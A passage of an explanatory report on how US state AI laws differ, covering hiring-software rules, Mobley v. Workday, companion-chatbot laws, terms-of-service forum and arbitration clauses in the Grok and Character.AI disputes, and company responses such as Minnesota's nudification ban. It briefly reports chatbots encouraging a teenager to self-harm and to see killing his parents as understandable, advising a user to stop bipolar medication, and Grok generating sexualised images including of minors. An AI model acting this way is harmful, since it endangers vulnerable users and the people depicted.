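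Weiser's office has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw wants the rules themselves to include a grace period of at least twelve months, because the promise doesn't bind anyone later. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also raised the short timetable at the hearing. For applicants, the promise means that an employer that merely neglects its notices in early 2027 faces little risk of enforcement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI's suit has suspended enforcement, so it may start even later.

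### The same rejection in other states

These differences affect borrowers less than job applicants. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender in any state must tell a rejected applicant the specific reasons or how to get them, normally within 30 days of receiving the application. Colorado lets a lender add the extra information it requires to that federal notice instead of sending a second one. Job applicants have no general federal right to an explanation, so their right to one depends much more on where they live.

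HB 3773, in force since January 2026, added AI to Illinois's civil rights law. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for such a group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these purposes. They don't have to explain a rejection or offer human review, but a worker can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and later go to court, which Colorado's notice rules don't allow.

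The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough on its own to show intent. An employer whose screening software rejects women twice as often as men therefore doesn't violate the act unless someone intended to discriminate. TRAIGA doesn't require private employers to tell applicants about the software. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, after allowing 60 days to fix the violation.

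One of California's two sets of rules, the regulations under its general privacy act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these regulations with Colorado's law. The California regulations apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as revenue of roughly $28 million or data on 100,000 people, while Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. The California regulations also cover only software that substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer is outside them if its recruiter knows how to interpret a score, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Colorado's law could still apply to that employer, because the score may have influenced the recruiter.

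Californians get more protection where the rules apply. Before using the software, a business must explain how it works. It must also let people either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Colorado has no opt-out. But California makes an exception for software that a business uses solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Businesses will claim that exception for many hiring tools. The privacy agency and the attorney general enforce these rules, and applicants can't sue under them.

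The second set of rules, from California's Civil Rights Council, has applied since October 2025. It makes clear that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated tools, requires employers to keep the tools' data for four years, and treats an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, as relevant evidence. Applicants can sue under that law, so these rules are probably more useful to them than the privacy rules.

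Connecticut's CART Act began to apply on 1 October 2026. According to Mills, one provision requires employers that must give official notice of large layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. This gives the public some information about why jobs are being cut, but it does not help applicants who were not hired.

### Mobley v. Workday

Federal discrimination law applies in every state, whether or not the state regulates AI. It protects job applicants from discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or, for people aged 40 and over, age. It covers most employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age claims. Applicants can challenge software that disproportionately screens out a protected group if the employer can't justify using it, even if nobody intended the bias.

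Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, but not the employers, in federal court in California. Workday argued that discrimination law didn't cover it because it did not make the hiring decisions.

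Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in July 2024. She reasoned that if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed Workday's software their traditional task of rejecting candidates, the company could be liable as their agent. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims of disproportionate effects proceed. In May 2025 she allowed other people over 40 across the country to be notified of the age claim so they could choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

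A nationwide group was possible partly because one federal statute governs every member's age claim, so the judge didn't face the *Shutts* problem of differing state laws. The case also shows that an applicant can pursue a claim against the software company without a state AI law, at least where a judge accepts Lin's reasoning.

Federal officials are now less likely to bring such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to claims based on disproportionate effects, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, later closed pending charges based only on those claims. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but few can pay for the statistical evidence that the commission could once have gathered.

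### Three applicants, three states

Suppose a retailer with 5,000 employees uses the same screening software nationwide. On 1 February 2027 it rejects three 52-year-old women, one each in Colorado, Illinois and Texas. Each suspects that her age counted against her.

The Coloradan can expect an explanation by 3 March. Under the August draft, if she asks for a human review that day, the retailer must acknowledge the request by 13 March and answer by 17 April. If the explanation shows that the software relied on the year she finished college, the notice law gives her no money, but she has evidence for an age discrimination claim. If the retailer sends her nothing, she can only complain to the attorney general, who would probably give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

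The Illinoisan knows that the retailer uses AI but not why it rejected her. She can still file a charge, and her lawyer can demand the software's records once the case is in court. The Texan may not know that the retailer used software at all. She also has the shortest state-law deadline, 180 days.

| | Colorado | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software is in use | Yes | Yes | No |
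| Explanation of the rejection | By 3 March 2027 | No | No |
| Human review | 45 days after asking (August draft), if commercially reasonable | No | No |
| Who can enforce the state's AI rules | Attorney general | The applicant or the state | Attorney general |
| Last day for a state discrimination charge | 28 November 2027 | 1 February 2029 | 31 July 2027 |
| Last day for a federal charge | 28 November 2027 | 28 November 2027 | 28 November 2027 |

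If each woman lost $20,000 in wages before finding other work, the federal age law would allow all three to recover that sum, or double if the retailer broke the law wilfully. But their chances of discovering that they had a claim would be very different. None of the three states gives applicants both Colorado's explanation and Illinois's right to sue.

### Companion chatbots

States also disagree about who should enforce rules on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable user could think otherwise, maintain a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, and remind children to take breaks. Anyone who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their loss or $1,000 per violation. The fees may matter most, since they make a small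 case worth a lawyer's time.

New York leaves enforcement of its companion law to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. Colorado's HB 26-1263, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broader duties than California's law in some respects. Operators must estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, give families account controls, and report to the attorney general every year. They may not present a chatbot's replies as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

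Under the August draft rules for the Colorado act, an operator measuring suicide risk would need a validated method, such as the Columbia scale that clinicians use. A conversation could count as continuous even if the user pauses or moves to another thread, presumably so that operators can't avoid their duties by treating each thread as a separate conversation. But the act sits in the same part of Colorado's code as SB 26-189, which provides that nothing in that part creates a new private right of action. A Colorado family would probably have to bring an ordinary injury claim instead of suing under the act.

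Even California's right to sue has limits. In the earlier example, a chatbot told a Californian to stop taking medicine for bipolar disorder. That customer is an adult who knew the chatbot was a machine and never mentioned suicide. SB 243 doesn't regulate bad medical advice as such, so the customer would still have to prove negligence or a defective product. Colorado's rule on professional services comes closer to covering this case, but it would apply only if the operator had presented the chatbot as a substitute for a doctor or therapist, and only the state could enforce it.

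## How terms of service decide where users can sue

The four chatbot customers had possible claims over their hospital bills, and the Californian also had one for $5,000 under the wiretap law. But all four had tapped "I agree" on the company's terms of service. Agreeing may move their claims to another state or out of the courts altogether, and may limit what they can collect, before any judge considers what the chatbot told them. The effect depends on what the terms contain, what the customers saw on the screen and, for some clauses, where they live.

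### What the clauses do

Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied the terms that their assistants downloaded for 86 AI products between January and May 2025.

| Clause | Effect | Share of the 86 products |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | Chooses which state's or country's law applies | 92% |
| Negligence disclaimer | Gives up claims that the company was careless | 85% |
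| Forum selection | Fixes the court or place for disputes | 81% |
| Arbitration | Replaces the judge and jury with a private decision-maker | 55% |
| Class waiver | Stops customers from suing as a group | 51% |
| Liability cap | Limits what a successful customer can collect | A substantial majority |

Arbitration clauses and class waivers were less common in the AI products' terms than in those of other online businesses, where an earlier survey of 100 firms found each in about two thirds of terms. The terms of 37 AI products sent disputes to California, presumably because their makers are based there. The terms of the chatbot Janitor AI referred to the courts of Netherlands County, California, which doesn't exist. Only two products' terms, including those of Microsoft's Copilot, applied the law of the user's home state or country. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, chose Hangzhou, according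 to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026).

States have little power over arbitration clauses, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that obstruct them. California's courts used to refuse to enforce many waivers of class actions in consumer contracts when the disputes involved small sums. The Supreme Court held that the federal act displaced California's rule in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple's suit over about $30 in sales tax that AT&T charged them on phones it advertised as free. A state therefore can't simply ban arbitration clauses in chatbot contracts.

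Plaintiffs' lawyers have responded to arbitration clauses by filing thousands of individual cases at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees in a consumer arbitration. If its share were $1,500 a case, 5,000 cases would cost it $7.5 million before any hearing. PPC Land (2026) reported that Amazon gave up arbitration in 2021 but brought it back in August 2026, with rules for handling large numbers of similar claims in batches.

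State law matters more for disclaimers and caps. Virginia courts refuse to enforce agreements that waive claims for negligently caused personal injury before the injury happens. California courts often enforce such agreements for ordinary negligence, unless the service is one the public needs. Virginians therefore have unusually good protection against these waivers, despite their state's harsh rule on shared blame. The governing-law clause may put that protection in doubt, because a company can choose the law of a state that enforces disclaimers more readily.

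In 2025, OpenAI and Character.AI required arbitration, while Anthropic sent users of its consumer products to courts in San Francisco and Google sent users of its consumer products to courts in Santa Clara County. All four chose California law. Newman and Sawicki note that OpenAI let users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account or of a change in the terms. Few people will think to do so before something goes wrong. OpenAI also capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. If the chatbot company in the example used the same cap and a court enforced it, a customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could collect $240 towards a $30,000 hospital bill.

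A lawyer has to find out which version of the terms a client accepted, because the terms of 76 of the 86 products allow the company, but not the user, to change them.

### Clicking a box and passing a link

These clauses have no force unless the user agreed to the contract. Courts ask whether the user had notice of the terms and assented to them, not whether the user read them. Requiring users to have read the terms would defeat nearly every online contract. Newman and Sawicki cite research by Bakos and colleagues, who found that 0.2 percent of internet users in a large sample opened the linked terms. Tushnet (2025), in *Visual comparison in online contract formation*, quotes the test for notice and assent from a case about a clothing retailer. The website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer must do something that unambiguously shows agreement, such as clicking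 a button or ticking a box.

Courts almost always find that users agreed to the terms if they had to tick a box beside "I agree to the terms", which lawyers call a clickwrap agreement. They usually find no agreement if the company merely put a link at the foot of its website and treated anyone who browsed as having agreed. Most disputes are about a design between the two, the sign-in wrap, in which a line near a button tells users that by continuing they accept the terms. Because users click only to sign up, the court has to decide whether they would have noticed that they were also making a contract.

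Contract law is state law, but California and Texas apply nearly the same test for whether a user has agreed to online terms. States differ more on whether the company has promised anything in return. In *Trimble v. Entrata*, decided on 11 August 2026, tenants had to tick a box before paying rent through an online portal. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and four other states, still refused to send their dispute over fees to arbitration, because the terms let the company change the agreement at any time without notice. Under Maryland law, a promise that a company can cancel at will does not count as a promise. Goldman's *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* calls such clauses "toxic" to the whole contract. Newman and Sawicki found that 47 of the 86 AI products had terms that the company could change without meaningful notice. Most American courts enforce such terms, so a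 Marylander might escape an arbitration clause that binds users of the same app elsewhere.

### Grok in New York and California

Elon Musk's companies have repeatedly tested their terms in court. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use on its own website or through X, Musk's social network. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) describes how X moved users' lawsuits from California to Texas in November 2024. Users had to file federal suits in the Northern District of Texas and state suits in Tarrant County, which contains Fort Worth. xAI's 2025 terms for Grok also named Tarrant County, and its 2026 terms added Wichita County.

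Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court in January 2026. X users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and she said it had made sexualised images of her, including some that showed her as a minor. xAI moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to transfer it to Texas. According to Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex*, St. Clair objected that her suit was over images others had made without her consent, not her own use of the platform. But Techdirt had pointed out in 2024 that X's new clause expressly covered disputes over other users' conduct and content. Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reported that xAI was also relying on terms it had updated the day after she gave the company notice.

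St. Clair conceded that she had seen the terms, and on 23 June 2026 the New York court enforced the Texas clause. She asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, to intervene. The trial judge found that she had not shown this request was likely to succeed and refused to delay the transfer while it was pending, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

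xAI had meanwhile sued St. Clair in Texas for breaking the contract by suing in New York. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying" in a filing described in Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In August, xAI asked the Texas judge to keep the suit alive (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*).

A person can, in principle, be liable for suing in the wrong court. In *Media Matters v. X* (2025), a media watchdog accused X's foreign affiliates of breaking X's terms by suing it abroad. The judge reasoned that Media Matters couldn't ask a foreign court to transfer those cases to America, so it had to bring a separate claim for breach of contract. That reasoning gives xAI little help, because xAI could ask the New York court for a transfer and got one. xAI's separate suit against St. Clair mainly adds to her legal costs, which could discourage other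 people from suing at home.

Austin Skaggs, a Californian, created a Grok account in September 2025 and typed in questions about his health and finances. He never conceded that he had seen the terms of service. In May 2026 he filed a proposed class action in San Jose, alleging that xAI had disclosed users' private information to other companies. xAI asked Judge Beth Labson Freeman to send the case to Texas, and on 13 August she refused.

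Grok's sign-up page had four buttons on a black background, for signing up through X, email, Apple or Google. Below them were the line "Already have an account? Sign in", an empty space and, at the bottom of the page, a grey sentence telling users that by continuing they agreed to the terms. The linked words were white and underlined. xAI called this a prominent banner directly beneath the buttons. Freeman found that it was neither prominent nor directly beneath them. Someone creating an account would stop reading at the sign-in line, which was meant for people who already had one. The white links were also hard to tell from the light grey text around them, and other white text on the page wasn't a link.

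xAI argued that Skaggs had agreed again each time he typed a question, because the chat page had a notice that messaging Grok meant accepting the terms. But the box for typing was near the top of the page and the notice was at the very bottom, where the links weren't even underlined. Freeman did accept that someone who chose to open an account, and kept using it for sensitive questions, should expect some terms to apply. She held that this didn't excuse the company from showing them clearly.

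xAI cited five earlier decisions that had enforced its own clause or X's, and Freeman found a difference in each. St. Clair and another plaintiff, Eliza Labs, had admitted seeing the terms. Eliza Labs, which makes AI agents, had also failed to show that Texas would be a "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). The Alabama judge in *Williams v. X Corp* (2025) hadn't considered whether a contract existed. In the other two, X's links were blue and sat between the sign-up buttons, and in one of these X had also displayed a banner about its new terms for a month.

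The plaintiff in one of the blue-link cases had no lawyer. Goldman (2025), in *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld*, thought the notice in that case was also too faint, and wrote that the process was "good enough to steamroller" someone representing himself. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp* (2026), a California judge sent a case to Texas after the plaintiff filed no response. These results suggest that a user's chance of staying in the court they chose depends heavily on having a lawyer who disputes the notice.

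xAI could also easily prevent future victories like Skaggs's. Requiring users to tick a checkbox accepting its terms would probably be enough. Goldman expects xAI to appeal the ruling, but a company normally can't appeal a refusal to transfer a case until the case is over, unless an appeals court agrees to intervene early.

In the third Grok case, four people filed a proposed class action in California over sexualised images, and xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause it or send it to Texas. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), xAI said that the three plaintiffs who used X, from South Carolina, Ohio and New Jersey, had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up page and had changed its terms again during the lawsuit. They also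 said that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions. On 28 September 2026, Pitts refused both requests (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*), although three judges in the same district had already enforced X's Texas clause.

### People who never agreed

The fourth plaintiff in that case, another South Carolina woman, is not alleged to use X. In February 2026 she learned that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he used Grok to turn childhood pictures of her into sexualized images of the two of them.

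Her position is different because a contract normally binds only the people who made it, so her father's agreement with xAI can't choose a court for her. The main exceptions cover people who claim some benefit under a contract they didn't sign. In *Media Matters v. X*, the judge thought the foreign affiliates had plausibly claimed such a benefit, because X's terms disclaimed liability on their behalf. A woman whose image someone has abused with a chatbot claims no benefit under the chatbot's terms.

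Two women with the same injury can therefore have different choices of court because one of them once opened an X account. A victim could even lose that choice by asking Grok to delete a fake picture, because under the notice on its chat page, anyone who messages Grok accepts the terms. After *Skaggs*, a California judge might well find the notice too faint to bind the victim, but the victim would have to litigate the point.

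The families of people shot at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge are in a similar position to the South Carolina woman, because a gunman's agreement with OpenAI does not bind his victims. The question is harder when a user dies and the user's relatives sue. Texas's Supreme Court held in 2009 that a worker's arbitration agreement also bound the family members who sued over his death. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2012 that a nursing-home resident's agreement did not bind her family's wrongful-death claim, because the claim belonged to them and they hadn't signed. If a chatbot user dies in each state after accepting the same terms, the Texas user's parents may have to go to arbitration, while the Illinois user's parents can ask for a jury.

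### A contract accepted at 15

In September 2025, a mother using the initials A.F. testified to a Senate subcommittee about her son, who has autism and had downloaded Character.AI in 2023. According to *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025), the app's characters encouraged him to cut himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

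A.F. had sued in Texas. She told the senators that Character.AI had forced the family into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, and that the contract capped the company's liability at $100. When the family began an arbitration to void the contract, she said, the company refused to take part. This is one side's account, but the company's court filing, which she attached, confirms that it demanded arbitration, though it does not mention the cap.

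Character Technologies, the company behind the app, had strong evidence that users had agreed to its terms. It told the Texas court that in July 2023 new users had to tick a box beside a blue link to the terms, and courts routinely enforce terms presented this way. A second child in the lawsuit was 11 and had joined in 2024 through a page with the notice next to the sign-up button.

Both children were minors, and state law generally lets minors cancel contracts. The company did not dispute that rule but argued that an arbitrator had to apply it, because the terms sent every question to the arbitrator, including whether the agreement was enforceable. It cited two federal appeals courts that had sent such questions to arbitrators. It also argued that the children couldn't cancel the contract while still wanting to use the app, and quoted the families' complaint, which said A.F.'s son would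 return to it "the first chance he gets". The families had alleged that the app was addictive, so the company was using a symptom of the alleged injury as a reason to enforce the contract.

A state's protection for children may therefore still apply but help a family only after private arbitration. Resisting arbitration in court also takes time. If a judge refuses to order arbitration, the company can appeal immediately, and the Supreme Court held in *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) that the trial court must pause the case until the appeal ends. A.F. said the company had warned the family of years of appeals.

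A court might well refuse to apply a $100 cap to a child's psychiatric injuries, but the cap can still discourage a family from suing or a lawyer from taking the case. Newman and Sawicki point to earlier research showing that firms often use waivers they can't enforce, which suggests that the waivers work by deterring people who believe them.

### One clause and two groups of customers

A court may enforce a clause on where to sue against some users who agreed to it and not others. Subscribers to OnlyFans, a site where people pay for creators' content, brought a proposed class action for false advertising in California. The company's terms sent disputes to the courts of England and Wales. Judge Fred Slaughter held in April 2025 that the clause covered the claims but that enforcing it would "substantially diminish" Californians' right to bring class actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans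 Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025). The clause still applied to three plaintiffs from other states.

California gives its residents this advantage by statute. Its main consumer law lets customers sue as a class and voids any agreement to give up the rights it creates. In 2001, a California appeals court relied on that law when it refused to enforce a clause requiring America Online's customers to sue in Virginia, whose state courts didn't allow consumer class actions. The OnlyFans ruling suggests that clauses choosing foreign courts may be unenforceable only for residents of some states. This casts some doubt on Newman and Sawicki's view that such clauses, which they found in 19 AI products, are probably unenforceable in the United States.

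Californians don't always win this argument. A proposed class action under the state's wiretap law against CaringBridge, a website where patients share health news, was sent to Minnesota under the site's forum clause. The plaintiffs can still argue there that California's privacy law should apply, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Buried Forum Selection Clause Sends CIPA Class Action to Minnesota* (2025), but the Minnesota court will use its own choice-of-law rules. The two cases are easier to reconcile if the right Californians stood to lose was the ability to bring a class action. A federal court in Minnesota can hear class actions, whereas the court in *Slaughter* thought that English courts would leave Californians substantially worse off.

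### The argument for a single court

Companies defend forum clauses mostly by arguing that they save money. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a passenger from Washington State slipped on a ship's deck, and her ticket required her to sue in Florida, where the company was based. The Supreme Court enforced the clause. It reasoned that a cruise line carries people from many places and could otherwise face lawsuits in all of them, and that a clear rule saves everyone the expense of arguing about where to sue. It also thought passengers benefited through lower fares.

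The argument applies at least as well to an AI company, since a chatbot can gain users in every state within a day. A single court can also become familiar with the technology and rule consistently. Suing a Californian developer in California may even help a user whose home state has injury law that is harsher on plaintiffs, as with the Georgian who breathed the fumes.

X's clause is harder to defend on these grounds. The company is based in Bastrop, near Austin, in a different federal district from the courts it chose. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the choice was "a form of judge shopping". The Northern District of Texas assigns cases according to the division in which a plaintiff files, so a company can predict its judge more easily than usual. Nolan reported that Republican presidents had appointed ten of the district's eleven active judges. One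 of them, Reed O'Connor, has owned Tesla stock and is hearing xAI's suit against St. Clair. X and xAI have not explained the choice.

A clause that saves the company money can also hurt the user. A woman in Ohio with a $1,000 claim won't hire a lawyer in Fort Worth, so moving the case there may end it. A forum clause does much less harm when she can still join a class action, but a class waiver prevents that. Newman and Sawicki therefore object most to combinations of clauses. They propose that legislators void the most one-sided terms and penalise companies that use several of them together, because a company that only risks losing an invalid clause has little reason to leave it out. They also warn that if disputes never reach court, judges will have fewer chances to work out how old doctrines apply to AI.

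A state legislature can prevent its residents from waiving their right to sue at home, much as European Union law generally does for consumers. But federal courts don't always defer to state policy when they enforce forum clauses, and a company can replace the clause with an arbitration agreement, which the state can't forbid.

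## What companies do when state rules differ

Terms of service can move a user's lawsuit to Texas, but they can't stop a state from fining a company whose product breaks that state's law. When one state has a strict rule, a company can follow it everywhere, build a separate version for that state, withdraw the feature there, move the activity elsewhere, challenge the law in court, or continue unchanged and accept the legal risk.

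Not all of these options work for every law. A company can comply with a Minnesota law about what residents can do with an app by switching off a feature for people there. Switching off a feature in California doesn't satisfy that state's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data, because a company normally trains one model for everybody. A company that tests cars can move its tests to another state's roads, but moving doesn't help an app company, because its users stay where they live.

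### An invented example of the costs

Suppose a company makes $100 million a year in profit from an AI photo editor sold nationwide, and a state restricts what the editor may do with pictures of real people. These figures are invented. A filter strict enough to satisfy the state also refuses harmless edits, which drives away customers and costs 5 percent of profit wherever the company uses it. A separate version costs $3 million a year for each state that needs one. If the company withdraws from the state, it loses all its profit there. If it ignores the law, it has a 10 percent chance each year of a $40 million penalty, or $4 million a year on average.

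| Yearly cost (invented) | One state, 2% of profit | One state, 12% of profit | Ten states with different rules, 4% of profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule everywhere | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million, if one filter satisfies all ten |
| Separate version for each state | $3.1 million | $3.6 million | $32 million |
| Withdrawal | $2 million | $12 million | $40 million |
| Running the risk | $4 million | $4 million | $40 million |

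The cheapest option is to withdraw from the small state, to offer a separate version in the large one, and to follow the strict rule everywhere once ten states have acted. With these numbers, the company would leave any single state that brings in less than about 3.2 percent of its profit. If the attorney general must first give companies time to fix a violation, and the yearly chance of a penalty falls to 1 percent, running the risk becomes cheapest in all three columns.

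A company that sues still has to choose one of the other options while the case continues. Suppose a suit costs $4 million and has a 30 percent chance of ending a law that would otherwise last five years. In the small state, winning saves $10 million, so the chance of winning is worth $3 million and the suit isn't worth bringing. In the large state, the chance is worth $5.4 million, so the suit is worth bringing. A company might still sue the small state if it expected other states to copy the law.

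### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota has about 1.7 percent of the country's population, so it resembles the small state in the example, but its penalties are much larger. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars anyone who controls a website or app from letting users "nudify" a picture, which means producing a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part the original didn't show. Tools that require real technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. People shown in the images can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

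Because no filter is perfect, a company that relies on one could still face large penalties under Minnesota's nudify ban. If Minnesotans tried to nudify 100,000 pictures in a year and a filter stopped 99.9 percent of them, the 100 that got through could cost the company $50 million. According to xAI's complaint, as described by Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, the company would be liable whether or not it knew about them.

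xAI, which makes the image tool Grok Imagine, sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. It argued that the law restricts free speech and covers far more than fake pornography. Gizmodo lists some of its examples, including shirtless men, swimwear and a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. Ellison's office replied that the law regulates a tool and not speech. It also cited an estimate that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

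On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification, mainly because xAI had asked for emergency relief nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). He refused again on 4 September, after a full hearing. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, he found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (*Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, and Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

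On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's nudification ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it reveals little about whether the law will survive. Ellison is the only defendant, so the order may not stop private suits under the law.

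By then, xAI had changed its product. It had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) gives more detail, all of it from xAI. The company said that it had disabled nudification for users in the state, that it had added restrictions to Grok Imagine that apply only there, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesotans had increased by more than 10 percent. Minnesotans could evidently still edit pictures, so xAI was offering them a more restricted version of the product rather than withdrawing it.

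xAI's rules already forbade users everywhere from nudifying real people, so it is odd that there was anything to disable. Probably the filter used elsewhere let through some pictures that Minnesota's definition covers, either because it missed them or because xAI doesn't regard them as nudification. xAI had set local limits before. In January 2026, it began blocking some edits of real people's pictures in places where those edits are illegal, according to Fortune (2026).

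xAI's ability to change its product for one state weakened its lawsuit. To get a law suspended, a company must show that it will suffer harm that money can't repair later. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that any financial harm was minor because xAI could adjust its tool. The same ability would also weaken a dormant Commerce Clause claim, since it suggests that the state's rule places little burden on business elsewhere.

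The local version also leaves Minnesotans exposed to users in other states. Jessica Guistolise, one of the women who testified for the bill, said that a friend of 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic images. If a man in Wisconsin did that to a woman in Minneapolis, a block on Minnesota users would not stop him. She could try to sue the company in Minnesota, because the statute lets the state's courts hear a case if the person suing lives there. The company would answer that Minnesota was regulating conduct in Wisconsin, and would cite the Eighth Circuit's decision against Minnesota's drug-pricing law.

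xAI has also sued users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards. That may deter some people, but it would do nothing to reduce a Minnesota fine.

xAI has challenged two other states' AI laws, with mixed results. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI won a pause in enforcement in Colorado. In California, where xAI objects to disclosing its training data, a judge refused to block the law, according to The American Bazaar. No court in the three cases has struck down a law, so xAI's main gain has been delay.

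### Face features in Illinois and Texas

Companies have withheld face recognition features from some states for years. In January 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app became popular for matching selfies with museum portraits, but people in Illinois and Texas couldn't use the feature. Sony didn't sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises its owners, in Illinois, and Google sold Nest cameras there without the function that identifies familiar faces. When Amazon's Ring added a similar function to its doorbells in December 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, which has its own ban on some private uses of face recognition.

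A company may be unable to make a separate version of a face-scanning doorbell that complies with the Illinois act, which requires a written release from each person scanned. A selfie app can show its user a consent form, but a doorbell scans couriers and neighbours who have never seen one. The company risks at least $1,000 for each of them, so withdrawal is the obvious response, even though Illinois has nearly 4 percent of the country's people.

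In May 2022, three months after Texas sued Meta over face scanning, the company switched off face filters on Instagram and its other apps in Texas and Illinois. Meta said the filters did not recognise anyone and that it only wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits. It also said it would offer them again to users who opted in, in effect a separate version with a consent screen. A company may withdraw a feature it believes is legal if defending it in court would cost too much.

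Google withheld the portrait feature in Texas four years before the state first enforced its biometric law, but it sold Nest devices there that recognised faces. The law's wording did not change in those four years. Texas's 2022 suit against Google, which the company later settled, covered Nest.

### AI therapy after the Illinois ban

In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with a patient's consent, note-taking. The ban does not cover self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

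Companies responded in at least three ways, according to an Associated Press report that September. Ash, an app designed for mental health support, stopped serving people in Illinois. Anyone who downloaded it there saw a message blaming "misguided legislation" and asking them to email their legislators. Earkick, a rival, stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and began calling it a chatbot for self-care. Other companies changed nothing while they waited to see how the state would interpret the law.

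Relabeling a product is the cheapest option, and it may be lawful, because the ban depends partly on what a company claims to offer. General chatbots such as ChatGPT remained available, though many people discuss their mental health with them. Ash's maker complained that the law had removed products built for mental health and left unregulated ones in place. The complaint is self-interested but hard to dismiss, because someone in Illinois who lost access to Ash could use ChatGPT instead. Nobody has measured how many people did so or whether they were worse off.

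Observers can also wrongly blame a state law for a withdrawal that happened around the same time. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, shut down its app on 30 June 2025, about a month before the Illinois ban. Its founder mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the federal Food and Drug Administration.

### Uber's move to Arizona

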